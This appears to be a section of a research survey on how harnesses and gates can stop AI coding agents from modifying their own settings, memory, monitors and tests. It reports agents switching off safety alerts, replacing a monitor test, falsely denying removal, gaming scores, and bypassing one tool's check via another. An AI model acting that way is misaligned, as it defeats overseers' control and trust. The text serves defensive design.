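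The easiest way to stop an agent from editing its own settings is to tell it not to. Li and colleagues judged such instructions and ten other kinds of defence against Anderson's three requirements. The table gives some of the grades.

| Defence | Always invoked | Tamperproof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | No | No | No |
| Marking outside text as untrusted | No | No | No |
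| Training the model to rank some instructions above others | Partly | No | No |
| Hooks, which intercept the agent's tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| A formal policy that a program outside the model enforces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A sandbox around the whole agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A rule in the prompt fails all three requirements for a reference monitor, however firmly it is worded. It isn't always invoked, because the model may not follow it, and the harness may drop it when shortening a long conversation to save space. It isn't tamperproof, because it reaches the model in the same input as the bug reports and web pages it is meant to govern, and text in any of those can override it. Nobody can verify it, because its effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour can't be fully inspected.

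Models often avoid overwriting other people's edits even when the harness doesn't stop them. Of the tools tested, only Claude Code's own file-writing tool checked whether somebody else had changed a file since the agent last read it. In all 99 valid runs with the real model, the other person's edit still survived, because the model either reread the file or added its text at the end. The researchers attribute this to the model's behaviour, not to any protection in the harness.

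A gate on self-modification can't rely on such habits because they come from the model's weights and instructions, which the agent may propose to change. If the bug-fixing agent rereads files because of an instruction to work carefully, replacing it with an instruction to work quickly may end the habit and leave no check in its place.

### Checks that cover one tool and not the next

An operating system can check every attempt by a program to open a file, whatever method the program uses. The harnesses often put the check in a single tool instead. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder even in bypass mode, but the agent had another tool without that check. In all five runs with the real model, the agent used the other tool to write a file outside the folder. In four of those runs, it did so after the file tool had blocked the write. The task called for the file,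 so the model had an ordinary reason to keep trying.

The file tools of Claude Code and Codex CLI had no such check in bypass mode. In their stricter modes, Claude Code asked for approval and Codex CLI relied on a sandbox that the operating system enforces. The sandbox is closer to what Anderson wanted because it applies to the whole process, not just one tool.

Network access followed the same pattern. The built-in web tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which machine the agent was trying to reach, but under all three harnesses another tool could reach an internal machine without that check. With the real model, Codex CLI's agent reached the machine in all five runs and Gemini CLI's in one. Claude Code's agent never tried, so its runs didn't test the barrier, and a different task or prompt might have produced a different result.

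Memory matters most for self-modification. All three harnesses put text that the agent wrote to a memory file back into the model's input at the next session, where the model could treat it as instructions. This behavior is built into the products and corresponds to the *note* and *recall* arrows in the earlier graph. A note in the user's general memory file loaded in every project, so an agent fixing bugs in one service could change how the same user's agent works on another. Deleting the file still left a copy of the text in the session transcript.

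Complete mediation therefore fails for memory by default. Scheduled jobs need the same attention. In Claude Code, a scheduled task remained after the researchers resumed a session, although it didn't run during the 200 seconds they waited.

In all 45 runs, a sub-agent, which an agent starts to handle part of its work, could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could. Delegation didn't give the agent any additional access, which is reassuring for a gate. But the harness didn't reduce access either, so a sub-agent that only has to summarise a log gets every permission its parent has.

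Stopping a task was also unreliable. In all five runs, Claude Code reported a background task as stopped and removed it from its list, but the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped its task correctly, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one. This affects rollback at a review gate, because an engineer may restore the old prompt while a job that the agent started under the bad one is still running, and the harness no longer lists that job. She should check in the operating system that it has ended.

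### Are hooks always invoked?

These results are hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' grading of hooks as always invoked and tamperproof. They give hooks these grades because a hook can block a tool call before it takes effect and runs outside the model. But in their list of 116 mechanisms, they class hooks and permission rules as degraded when the rules serve to filter what the agent may do, because a blocked action can pass in another form that has the same effect. They also say hooks face the same timing flaws that defeated an older technique for intercepting programs' requests to the operating system.

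Their explanation is that Anderson's requirements apply to a mechanism, not a whole system, and that a check outside the model is impossible to bypass "only for the path it covers". On that reading, the grade describes what a hook can do on paths where it is installed, while the experiments show what happens on paths without one.

Anderson was stricter with the HIS 635, whose supervisor mostly ran unchecked. By his standard, a hook in a harness with an unrestricted command tool would get "partly" at most. The tamperproof grade also needs a condition, because the agent may be able to remove the hook if the harness reads its list of hooks from a file that the agent can write.

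The sandbox more plausibly meets all the reference-monitor requirements, provided it covers every process the agent starts. But it can't distinguish an approved prompt from an unapproved one. The bug-fixing agent's company could use the sandbox to help ensure that only the gate can write to the deployed configuration. A hook would still be useful to notify the agent that it has to submit a proposal, but enforcement wouldn't depend on the hook.

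### What the agent can write to

Several of the tests bear on whether the agent can alter what is supposed to control it.

| Result | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent writes its own settings in bypass mode | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Agent writes its own settings in edits mode | No | No | 5 of 5 |
| Agent rewrites its own transcript in bypass mode | Yes | Yes | No |
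| Resumed session accepts a forged record | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Agent prints another process's secret when asked | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The settings result is a limited failure of tamper resistance. Li and colleagues showed that the agents could write to the settings file, but not that the harness then used the new settings. Elsewhere they call this "self-escalation", which implies more than the experiment showed. The second row is encouraging because it shows that a mode can protect the settings file while still letting the agent edit other files.

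The researchers classed read-only configuration as missing, which by their definition means they found no counterpart in the documentation, though one may still exist. A company can supply the protection itself by keeping the settings file under a separate account, as it would the gate's own files. That protection doesn't depend on the harness's permission mode.

The harness's transcript of a session is, in practice, also the log of what the agent did. Gemini CLI's agent failed to rewrite its transcript only because a filter meant for something else blocked the attempt. When the researchers added a forged record in the right format and resumed the session, all three harnesses presented it to the model as a message from the user. The researchers don't consider this an exploit, because it requires write access to the user's files, and they have notified the vendors.

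That reasoning suits an outside attacker, who usually lacks such access. It is weaker when the company wants to control the agent itself, which often has that access already. The transcript therefore can't replace a log that the agent can't reach. A gate also must not accept a "yes" in the conversation as approval, because the conversation may contain a message that no user sent. The engineer's signature on the hashes avoids this problem.

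Codex CLI's reviewer, a model that approves or refuses risky actions, stores its verdict in a file that the agent can write to. Nobody has shown that changing the file would let a refused action through. But a file the agent can change would be the wrong place for a gate to keep approvals, even if the reviewer never made a mistake.

Under every harness, a process could also read the environment variables of another process run by the same user, where developers often keep passwords and access keys. Gemini CLI's agent hid the secret before printing its answer, but the researchers attribute this to the model rather than the harness. If the gate runs under the agent's account, the agent may be able to read a credential meant only for the gate.

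Approvals expire, so enforcing them requires the correct time. A false date in a note had no effect in 30 runs because the agents checked the system clock, but the agents accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs. The enforcement component should therefore read its own clock and never ask the agent whether an approval is still valid.

### Models that review an agent's actions

Claude Code and Codex CLI can both use a second model to judge actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. Li and colleagues simulated five kinds of reviewer failure in both harnesses, such as an empty reply or a lost connection. In all ten tests, the harness blocked the action after one to three minutes of retries. This is one of the best results in the study, and it matches the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

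The reviewers also let ordinary work continue. Codex CLI's reviewer approved 30 of 30 harmless actions, and Claude Code's approved 14 of the 15 that reached it. In the remaining case, Claude Code's reviewer described an action on a harmless test file as irreversible destruction and told the agent it could try another tool. That advice is risky in a harness whose checks differ from tool to tool, because switching tools could let the agent avoid a check.

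A model is nevertheless a poor fit for Anderson's third requirement. Analysts can list the few inputs to a program that compares two hashes, but Claude Code's reviewer read between 30,000 and 180,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for each action it judged, up to about the length of a long novel. Both reviewers read the agent's action, and Codex CLI's also reads the agent's justification for it. A persuasive justification may influence the verdict, much as an agent's explanation may influence an engineer.

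The researchers didn't try to mislead either reviewer, so their study gives no catch rate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports catch rates from OpenAI's tests of Auto-review, its reviewer for Codex. On invented cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent went too far on its own, for example by weakening a security setting. It refused 99.3% of actions that resulted from three kinds of malicious instructions in outside text. When the tests included deletions and data tampering, that figure fell to 90.2%, though OpenAI considered most of the additional misses minor.

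Human and automated testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of security, and they don't expect systems of this kind ever to provide firm guarantees. They add that it can't protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model may send a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't review actions.

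### The case for permissive modes

Stricter modes have drawbacks that may explain why vendors also offer looser ones. Trębacz and colleagues argue that constant requests for approval can themselves reduce security. In its default mode, Codex can read files, edit them in one area and run commands inside the sandbox. Anything else, even a routine network request, has to wait for the user's approval. Long jobs become impractical because they may stop every few minutes.

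Users respond in ways that reduce their protection. Some switch to Full Access mode, in which the sandbox blocks nothing. Others write standing exceptions that are far too broad, as a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had done. Others approve commands they don't understand, which is consistent with the approval rates Anthropic measured. This is a strong argument for something between strict mode and Full Access, since a strict mode doesn't protect people who switch it off.

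Auto-review is OpenAI's compromise. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and asked the user after the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

The published rates give a rough upper limit on how many harmful requests auto-review approves. It approved 99.1% of real requests, so it refused 0.9%. If it catches 90.3% of harmful requests in real use, as it did with the invented cases of agents going too far, then at most about 1% of requests were harmful, and it approved at most about one harmful request in every 1,000 requests. At 720 requests per 10,000 actions, that is less than one harmful approval per 10,000 actions. The true figure could be higher if real cases are harder to recognise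 than invented ones.

Such a rate may well be acceptable for ordinary bug fixing, where most mistakes affect one task, but it is less acceptable for the agent's own configuration, where one harmful change can affect every later task. The argument from interruptions is also weaker for self-modification, because the agent changes itself far less often than it calls tools, and those changes can wait.

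The company can therefore let the agent fix bugs in a permissive mode and still require an engineer's approval for changes to the agent's configuration. But harnesses often keep project notes and settings in the same folder as the code. If the sandbox lets the agent edit that whole folder, the agent can change those files without crossing the sandbox boundary, and neither Auto-review nor a person will check the change. The company should keep those files outside the area the agent can write to and make sure the permissive mode doesn't remove that restriction.

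### Two agents that weakened their own monitoring

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its agents had weakened the systems that monitor for misbehaviour. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), both agents were doing ordinary engineering work. Like the coding agent that replaced its own model in Irregular's test, they were not directed by an attacker. Both used models OpenAI had already released publicly, and no third party's website or service was broken into, as Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* notes.

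The first incident took place on October 3, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. A researcher had asked a GPT-6.1 Sol agent to build test tasks from employees' feedback on Slack, and told it not to post anything there. The Czech site Smartmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* reports that 82 messages later, the agent applied this instruction to automatic safety alerts. It had at first concluded that the instruction didn't cover alerts, and its sub-agent had warned against silencing them, but it then had them switched off. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received them. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

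Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent was copying part of a program from a reference version that had no monitor. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When it passed the job to a sub-agent, it weakened this instruction to monitoring "as appropriate", and both agents took that as permission to leave the monitor out. They also replaced a test that required the monitor with one that required its absence. When the user asked whether the monitor was gone, the agent said it hadn't removed the monitor.

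The instruction never to disable the monitor was a rule in a prompt, and it failed when one agent paraphrased it for another, though no one was trying to override it. In the Sol incident, an instruction about Slack messages displaced a safeguard that the researcher hadn't mentioned. Both are failures of tamper resistance, because the agents could change the monitoring of their own work. The altered test is a good reason to keep such tests in a repository the agent can't write to. Given the false denial, it also makes sense for the engineer to check the files instead of asking the agent.

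According to Help Net Security, OpenAI also reported several cases in which an agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. The company was still monitoring the agent but not what it had launched, which is a failure of complete mediation. The failure rate can't be calculated without the total number of launches.

This monitoring may not have been a reference monitor at all. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system OpenAI was using in March that reviewed sessions after they had ended and sent suspicious ones to people. Such a system can detect a harmful action but can't prevent it. Its failures are also hard to notice, because nobody complains when alerts stop arriving. By contrast, if somebody removes a gate that holds the only deployment credential, nothing deploys and people soon complain. In these two incidents, OpenAI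 didn't assign its highest severity level, the only one that immediately pages its security team, and no automatic system stopped either run.

Where the monitor runs makes a large difference. According to Smartmania, OpenAI says agents can't easily switch off monitoring in Codex because it runs in the service that handles requests to the model, which agents can't access. Evaluation pipelines offered less protection, partly because OpenAI hadn't required monitoring for weaker models such as GPT-6 Luna. Such an exemption leaves legitimate programs unmonitored, and an agent may copy one of them for work that needs monitoring. Under Anderson's rule about exemptions, those programs belong to the trusted computing base.

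OpenAI has since specifically instructed Auto-review to block attempts to disable monitoring. This should help, but the company already required Auto-review for all internal use of Codex and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures. If Auto-review still judges only requests to leave the sandbox, as Trębacz and colleagues described in April, it will miss an edit to a monitor whose code is inside the sandbox.

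A second planned measure is closer to a reference monitor. OpenAI intends to require a safety case, a reasoned argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of work its agents launch, and to automatically terminate any work without a valid one, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*. Like Google's check on programs in its data centres, this would control what can run, regardless of which agent had removed the monitor or why. That is useful because OpenAI says it doesn't "yet have a satisfying explanation" for what the agents did. It is testing whether they were merely too persistent or tend to avoid monitoring. The check would work in either case, provided that the agents can't write the safety cases or choose their work's category.

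## How do self-improving systems gate their own changes?

Several teams have built gates for agents that change themselves. In five of the seven gates compared below, a program tests and approves most changes without an engineer. The builders have generally kept the agent from altering the gate. But some changes take effect before the gate approves or rejects them, and only one system comes with proofs about the code that enforces its rules.

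The number of proposals explains much of this. In one experiment from September 2026, agents proposed 2,306 changes to their own instructions over 16 runs. An engineer spending 30 minutes on each would have needed 1,153 hours to review them.

### From proofs to test scores

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent published in 2025, edits its own code and evaluates the changes with a benchmark instead of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required. Each new version attempts a set of programming tasks, and its score helps determine whether later versions descend from it. The agent sometimes raised its score by gaming the tests, as Ganesan notes in *Infinity Machine* (2026).

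A single score can also hide damage, because an edit that fixes one problem may cause another. The gate in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* checks for this. It governs short written rules that the agent adds to its own instructions, and works in five steps:

1. *Detect*: after each turn, an evaluation service scores the agent's work and looks for a stall or a drop.
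2. *Notice*: the harness posts the problem in a workspace that the agent can consult.
3. *Heal*: the agent writes a rule meant to prevent the problem.
4. *Replay*: the harness reruns up to three sessions that failed in the same way and up to two in which something had gone well, all with the new rule in force.
5. *Decide*: the rule stays if it raises the score it was meant to improve by at least 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in at least one failed session, and no score falls by 0.05 or more in any session.

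The researchers ran agents with and without this harness in 16 matched pairs, across four models and four sets of tasks. The gate rejected 1,062 of the 2,306 proposed rules. Of these, 383 were rejected because they failed replay, and 211 of the 383 (55%) had fixed their target but made something else worse. Another 420 rules passed replay, so those 211 were about a quarter of all the rules that replay decided. A reviewer who checked only whether each rule fixed the reported problem would have approved all 211.

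The true share could be higher or lower. The harness replayed at most two successful sessions per round, so it probably missed some damage. But agents behave differently from run to run, and a single chance drop in a score is enough to reject a rule. Five sessions with four scores each give 20 chances of a drop. If each drop had an independent 3% chance of occurring by luck, the gate would reject 46% of harmless rules. The researchers haven't measured how often a second replay would give the same result.

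The agents completed more of their work with the harness in all 16 pairs, but the difference was statistically clear in only two. The researchers didn't compare the gate with simply accepting every rule, so the improvement may have come from the rules rather than the gate.

An agent can still get worse when each new rule passes its own test. In one run, the gate approved every rule, but as the number of active rules rose from 13 to 70, the agent went from slightly better than the unmodified version to slightly worse. The harness also retests all active rules together, but only on stored failures, and the retest didn't detect the decline. An engineer who reviews one proposal at a time could easily miss it too.

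When the harness can't replay a session, it checks whether the problem returns in the next three sessions. This weaker test doesn't check for damage elsewhere. On one set of command-line tasks, it was the only test available, and the gate rejected no changes in four runs.

A rule has to influence the agent during its trial, or the trial would measure nothing. The gate therefore controls only which changes are kept, and complete mediation fails during the trial because changes take effect before the gate approves them. This may not matter much for a rule about wording an email, but a rule about deleting files could do harm in a single session.

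The researchers also assume the agent doesn't work against the gate. They keep the evaluator, the gate, the stored sessions and the approval record out of reach of the agent's tools, which is a good start on tamper resistance. They don't defend against an agent that stores its behaviour somewhere the gate doesn't check, such as a memory file.

### A fixed kernel and an editable genome

The Infinity Machine, which Ganesan built to search for solutions to open research problems, separates the parts the system may change from those that could falsify its grades if changed. The editable "genome" holds prompts, tools, skills, a playbook of lessons and the procedure for proposing changes. The fixed "kernel" holds the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the spending limits, the archive of old versions and the gate. The agents work in sandboxes that don't contain the kernel's files.

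A change to the genome goes through these steps:

1. *Propose*: an agent reads the records of recent runs and suggests one edit, with its evidence and a prediction of what the edit will fix.
2. *Check*: the kernel rejects the edit if it touches anything outside the genome or changes more than 12 files.
3. *Grade*: the kernel compares the edited version with the current one on three programming tasks, and on two more that it holds out as a check.
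4. *Decide*: the kernel accepts the edit only if neither group's score falls by more than 0.03 and the cost is no more than 1.5 times the current version's.
5. *Park*: an edit that gains more than 0.3 waits for a person.

Only suspiciously good changes therefore wait for a person to review them. This makes some sense, because a sudden large gain may mean that the agent has found a flaw in the test. Agents in the Infinity Machine gamed their scoring programs four times during the research tasks, usually within one round. But a harmful edit that doesn't change the scores never reaches a person. The current version had also scored 0.927 on the first group of tasks and 1.000 on the second, and the scale appears to stop at 1. If so, no edit could have gained more than 0.073, which is too little to trigger human review.

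The gate has fully graded only one change that the system derived itself, an addition of four lessons to the playbook. The score on the first group rose from 0.927 to 0.944, but the cost doubled, so the kernel rejected the change. The rejection followed the rules, but it is very little evidence about how well the gate would catch a harmful edit. Every research result came from the original genome.

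Ganesan, by contrast, changed the kernel repeatedly. The changes included bug fixes and three new sets of hand-written search strategies, and some of the best results followed them. Ganesan discloses this and classes the strategies as kernel changes, not as self-improvement. The running agents cannot reach the kernel, but one person working with an AI assistant from the same model family as the agents could change it without a second approval.

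In a separate autonomous mode, agents also write the scoring program for a research problem, and three checks replace the human approval it would otherwise need. The kernel tries the program on cases with known answers, one agent tries to fool it, and another checks the final result without seeing the program. In three runs, these checks caught an outdated record but passed a scoring program that gave better solutions lower scores. Ganesan had made the same error when setting up another task, but noticed it before any agent started work. This is only one case each for the automated checks and the human. The automated checks tested whether a solution was valid, but nobody had told them to test whether a better one scored higher.

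### When may a change skip the person?

Under Wang and Qi's general rule, a change may go live without human review only if the platform has kept the old version and has measured the verifier's strength and found it high enough. If either condition is unmet or unknown, the platform refuses the change and records what is missing, so that a person can see what is waiting and why.

The rule lets a change skip human review if *g* = 0 and *σ* ≥ *σ*ₘᵢₙ. The variable *g* is 0 if the platform can undo the change by restoring the old version, and 1 if a new undo procedure must be created and approved. The verifier's strength, *σ*, is its agreement with a trusted reference, and the minimum, *σ*ₘᵢₙ, depends on how much harm a bad change would do.

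To calculate *σ*, Wang and Qi use the Matthews correlation:

*σ* = (*ab* − *cd*) / √((*a* + *c*)(*a* + *d*)(*b* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

Here *a* is the number of runs that both the verifier and the reference pass, *b* the number both fail, *c* the number only the verifier passes, and *d* the number only the reference passes. In one test, the reference passed 38 of 80 simulated airline-service conversations and failed 42. A language model acting as judge wrongly passed four and wrongly failed eight, so *a* = 30, *b* = 38, *c* = 4 and *d* = 8. The score is (1,140 − 32) / √(34 × 38 × 42 × 46), or about 0.70. Wang and Qi give a score of 0 to a verifier that passes everything, even if most runs are good and it is usually right.

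All four wrong passes behind the 0.70 result came from the same task, repeated four times. Allowing for this repetition, the true value could be anywhere between 0.36 and 1. To show that a judge wrongly passes no more than 5% of bad work, a company would need about 59 different tasks that the agent had failed, and the judge would have to reject the agent's work on every one.

Wang and Qi also don't know how strong a verifier needs to be. They expected weaker verifiers to choose worse changes, and their results suggested this in one of two domains, but the experiment was too small to confirm it. They leave each platform to work out its own minimum. Until a platform has done so, it can soundly use the rule to refuse a change but has no firm basis for approving one.

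They have better evidence that a company has to measure its verifier at all. Their platform used a language model as a judge to score sets of training data before fine-tuning. The judge was supposed to give a lower score when a few tasks dominated the set. In 9 of 37 configurations, it gave the same score however lopsided the data were, and reported no error. All nine used the smallest of three judge models, which was the one in production. The two larger models responded to the imbalance when given the same data.

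On this platform, a person still had to approve fine-tuned weights, so the faulty judge couldn't release a new model by itself. But a person relying on its score would not have learned about the imbalance in the data. Wang and Qi recommend testing the judge by deleting the property it should be scoring and checking whether the score changes. They also found that a prompt that set a maximum score for lopsided data worked much better than a general instruction. The judge complied in all 30 matched runs, compared with none under the original wording.

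### When the agent writes its own tests

Measuring a verifier doesn't help for long if the agent can rewrite it. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write programs to play Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model could edit both its program and the tests used to score it. On Pong, six of the seven models ended with the worst possible score, −21 (random play scored −20.7), although their own tests gave them between 0.83 and 1.00 out of 1.

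This can happen without any attempt to cheat. A model that misunderstands the game may write a program and a test that share the misunderstanding, and the program will pass. The bug-fixing agent could make the same kind of mistake if it wrote both a new instruction and its test.

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on gates that use only evidence the agent can see. Let *α* be the chance that the gate rejects a harmless change and *β* the chance that it accepts a harmful one. Then

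*α* + *β* ≥ 1 − *TV*,

where *TV* measures how differently harmless and harmful changes look in that evidence, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). If *TV* is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so at least one must be 40% or more. The result doesn't show that an agent's own tests are always this uninformative, but it does show that no cleverer way of reading them can make up for missing information.

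The Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL) lets the agent keep its tests but no longer uses them to approve changes. The harness runs the old and new programs on hidden cases and accepts the new one unless it is clearly worse. The agent learns only whether the harness accepted the new program. After a rejection, the harness restores both the old program and the old tests.

On the game Breakout, all six models in this part of the study did better with SEAL than without protection, and their average final score rose from 9.1 to 21.5. When the agents could see the scores from the hidden cases, the average was only 15.4, which is some evidence that hiding those scores helps. But Guo and colleagues ran each combination only three times, and the results varied widely.

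SEAL compares each version with the one before it and tolerates small losses, so the losses can add up. If the tolerance were 5%, fourteen successive changes could leave a program about half as good as the original. The gate should therefore also compare each version with the original.

Hidden tests can be wrong too, especially if a language model scores them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an early prototype that promoted a broken prompt because its measured error had fallen from 0.96 to 0.92. In Wahi's later system, PROCTOR, one model diagnoses failures, another drafts a change and a third judges the draft. None of the three has tools. A coordinating agent applies the draft only if it passes mechanical checks and the judge approves. The agent then reruns the training cases and keeps the change only if the pass rate hasn't fallen.

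In PROCTOR, a failed mechanical check always overrides the judge's approval. A human review gate needs the same rule for hash and signature checks. The rule makes less sense for performance tests, because an engineer may have a good reason to accept a slower agent that is more careful. PROCTOR's weak point is the coordinating agent, which has access to every tool and so has to be trusted completely.

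### Returning to a version that still works

Wang and Qi's rule relies on rollback, which they tested on prompts. Restoring the stored prompt returned the agent to its original behaviour, as far as they could measure. When they hid the old prompt and had a model write three replacements, none of them restored that behaviour. On the 30 training tasks, the replacements' outcomes matched the original agent's less often than chance variation would explain, by 16 percentage points. A company should therefore always keep the old text, which costs almost nothing.

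Rollback can't reverse what the agent did in the meantime. Wang and Qi tried three approved prompt edits on 50 airline tasks. About 25% of the outcomes changed, compared with 8% when they ran the unchanged agent again, so the edits altered about 17% of tasks. The agent newly solved 18 tasks and newly failed 20, so its average success rate hardly moved, and an engineer watching only the average would have missed the changes.

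The test used simulated customers and only three edits, so a real service could be quite different. But under the rule, a change can skip human review however many tasks it affects, as long as the old version still exists. A company could reduce the risk by first using a new prompt on only one task in ten. At the rate Wang and Qi measured, the prompt would then alter fewer than 2% of all tasks before anyone had to decide whether to keep it.

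The old version may also have become unsafe. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had language models repeatedly optimise small programs that check permissions before acting. Every optimised program passed the initial tests. Some had become faster by reusing an earlier permission instead of checking it again, which Saltzer and Schroeder had warned against. The researchers then added a new way to withdraw permission, and many of the faster programs kept acting after their permission was withdrawn. The original programs, which checked every time, still worked correctly.

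In 48 histories, researchers kept an archive of programs and chose among them with existing software, including unchanged selection code from the Darwin Gödel Machine. A gate that relied on old scores kept an unsafe program in use in 22 of the histories, even though the archive contained a correct alternative every time. After the researchers retested the archived programs and updated their scores, none of the chosen programs was unsafe on the main tests, but three were still unsafe on a separate set.

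It also matters which version the gate rechecks, because an approval based on an earlier score can go out of date even if nobody edits the program. In a related experiment with 72 histories, testing only the version used as the starting point for the next edit left all 22 unsafe programs running. Testing the version about to run removed all of them on the main tests.

Refusing bad changes doesn't help if the current version is already bad. Zhang and colleagues started from 42 programs that had already failed and asked two models for replacements. The gate rejected the current program and both proposed replacements in six cases with one model and eight with the other. In all 14 cases, returning to the original restored safety and keeping the current program did not.

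Keeping the old version after a refusal is a safe default only while that version passes the current tests. Otherwise, the gate should return to an earlier version that passes, or pause the agent if none does. In the main study, this kind of rollback ended with fully correct programs that cost on average over 43% less to run, excluding testing costs. These programs had an exact definition of an unauthorised action, which a company doesn't have for most prompts.

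### Limiting authority instead of judging changes

A gate can strictly limit what a change could let the agent do, so that no one has to judge whether the change is good. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in a harness written in Lean 4, a language in which programmers can also prove theorems about their code. A person decides what the agent may use, such as certain folders or network connections. When the agent starts, L3M creates a token for each permission. Any operation that accesses files, the network or the model needs the right token, and a tool without it can't make the request.

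When the agent writes a new tool, the tool's type lists the tokens it needs. A program checks that list against the agent's existing permissions, so the agent can gain abilities without gaining authority. Eisenach and colleagues prove several properties of the checks that enforce this:

- A new agent's permissions never exceed those of the agent that created it.
- No agent can give itself permissions.
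- Under the default settings, an action always goes to review if nothing can undo it and no token limits its reach.

They also state what each proof leaves out. For example, the build process stops programs from forging tokens, but no theorem proves this. The proofs still come much closer to Anderson's third requirement than a test score does, because they cover every case within their assumptions.

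In a review, a second model first discusses the action with the agent, and they may find a safer way to do the same work. If they don't, a person sees the proposed effect and decides whether to approve it. When a person approves a build file that an agent may edit, the approval is tied to a hash of the file's text.

L3M lets an agent freely edit its own copy of its instructions, its preferences, and its rules for reacting to events. The agent needs a person only to publish the instructions for other agents to use. If the bug-fixing agent changed its instructions so that it stopped running the billing team's tests, it would still be within every proved limit. L3M therefore protects well against an agent giving itself new powers, but not against it becoming careless with the powers it already has.

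*AskALCF*, a support system for supercomputer users, can draft a change to its documentation and prepare it for review, but its account can't merge the change. Named owners have to approve it. The developers also used experts' written reasons to improve how the system diagnoses its own failures, and its diagnoses then matched the experts' in 123 of 150 cases, up from 108.

No documentation change has completed the process yet, so the step that puts an approved change into use has never run. This may mean little because the system is new, but its approval policy is the strictest of the seven and has been used the least.

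### The seven gates compared

These grades are judgments based on the published designs. A "yes" means the design meets the requirement under its stated assumptions, not that it has withstood an attack.

| Gate | Who decides | Always invoked | Tamperproof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Healing Harness | Replay tests, or later sessions | No: rules act during the trial | Yes, if the agent doesn't work against it | No: model judges and at most five replays |
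| Ganesan's Infinity Machine | Tests, with a person for gains above 0.3 | Yes, for the genome | Yes against the agents, but the operator can change the kernel alone | No: several bugs appeared in use |
| Wang and Qi's platform | A verifier, with a person for weights | Yes | Unknown: the design sets hostile agents aside | Partly: the platform measures its verifiers |
| Guo and colleagues' SEAL | Hidden tests | Yes | Yes | Partly: a simple rule, but a small sample of cases |
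| Wahi's PROCTOR | Mechanical checks, a model judge and tests | Yes | Partly: one agent holds every tool | Partly: fixed checks, but also a model judge |
| Eisenach and colleagues' L3M | Fixed checks, then a model or a person | Yes for permissions, no for the agent's own instructions | Yes, if programs can't forge tokens | Mostly: proofs with stated assumptions |
| *AskALCF* | People | Yes, but never used from start to finish | Yes, while the repository's settings hold | No: ordinary software and human judgment |

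The designs do best on tamper resistance, probably because it is easy to see that an agent shouldn't grade itself. They do worst on verifiability, where SEAL's comparison and L3M's permission checks come closest to meeting the requirement. Both are simple because something else handles the difficult question of whether a change is good.

### Does skipping the person break complete mediation?

Complete mediation requires a check on every change, but it doesn't require a person to make the decision. Anderson's mechanism only looked up an entry in a table. Suppose a company's enforcement part holds every proposed change until it receives an engineer's signature or, for some types of change, a verifier's. The company has replaced only the decision part, and mediation is still complete because no change bypasses the check.

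The company has changed its policy, though, and can no longer say that every change needs an engineer's approval before it takes effect. It should state plainly which changes a verifier may approve. Otherwise, people elsewhere in the company may assume that an engineer has read a prompt that nobody has read.

Wang and Qi's platform makes this kind of replacement. Every change must be evaluated, and none goes live if the evaluation fails or can't run. The Self-Healing Harness, however, breaks complete mediation because its rules influence the agent while the gate's decision is still pending. L3M breaks it for the agent's own instructions, because edits to them never reach a gate. Replacing the automated decision with an engineer's would fix neither problem.

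As with risk tiers, how changes are sorted is part of the gate. Wang and Qi's platform sorts them by what they modify, so an agent can't get new weights approved by describing them as a prompt edit. This method is hard to get wrong, but it is a crude guide to harm because one sentence in a prompt can do more harm than a small adjustment to the weights. The Infinity Machine sorts changes by the size of the gain, which is a poor guide when the tests don't measure the harm a change does.

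Replacing the engineer may improve some decisions. No automated gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else, but engineers miss many harmful changes too. The company could test the engineer and the verifier on the same planted harmful changes and compare how many each catches. If the verifier does better on routine memory notes, it makes sense to let it approve them and save the engineer's time for changes to weights, permissions and the gate itself.

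That comparison would provide little evidence about changes that an agent had shaped, over many attempts, to satisfy that verifier. Wang and Qi's paper and the Self-Healing Harness both exclude agents that work against the gate, so their results don't show whether a verifier could safely replace the engineer in that case.
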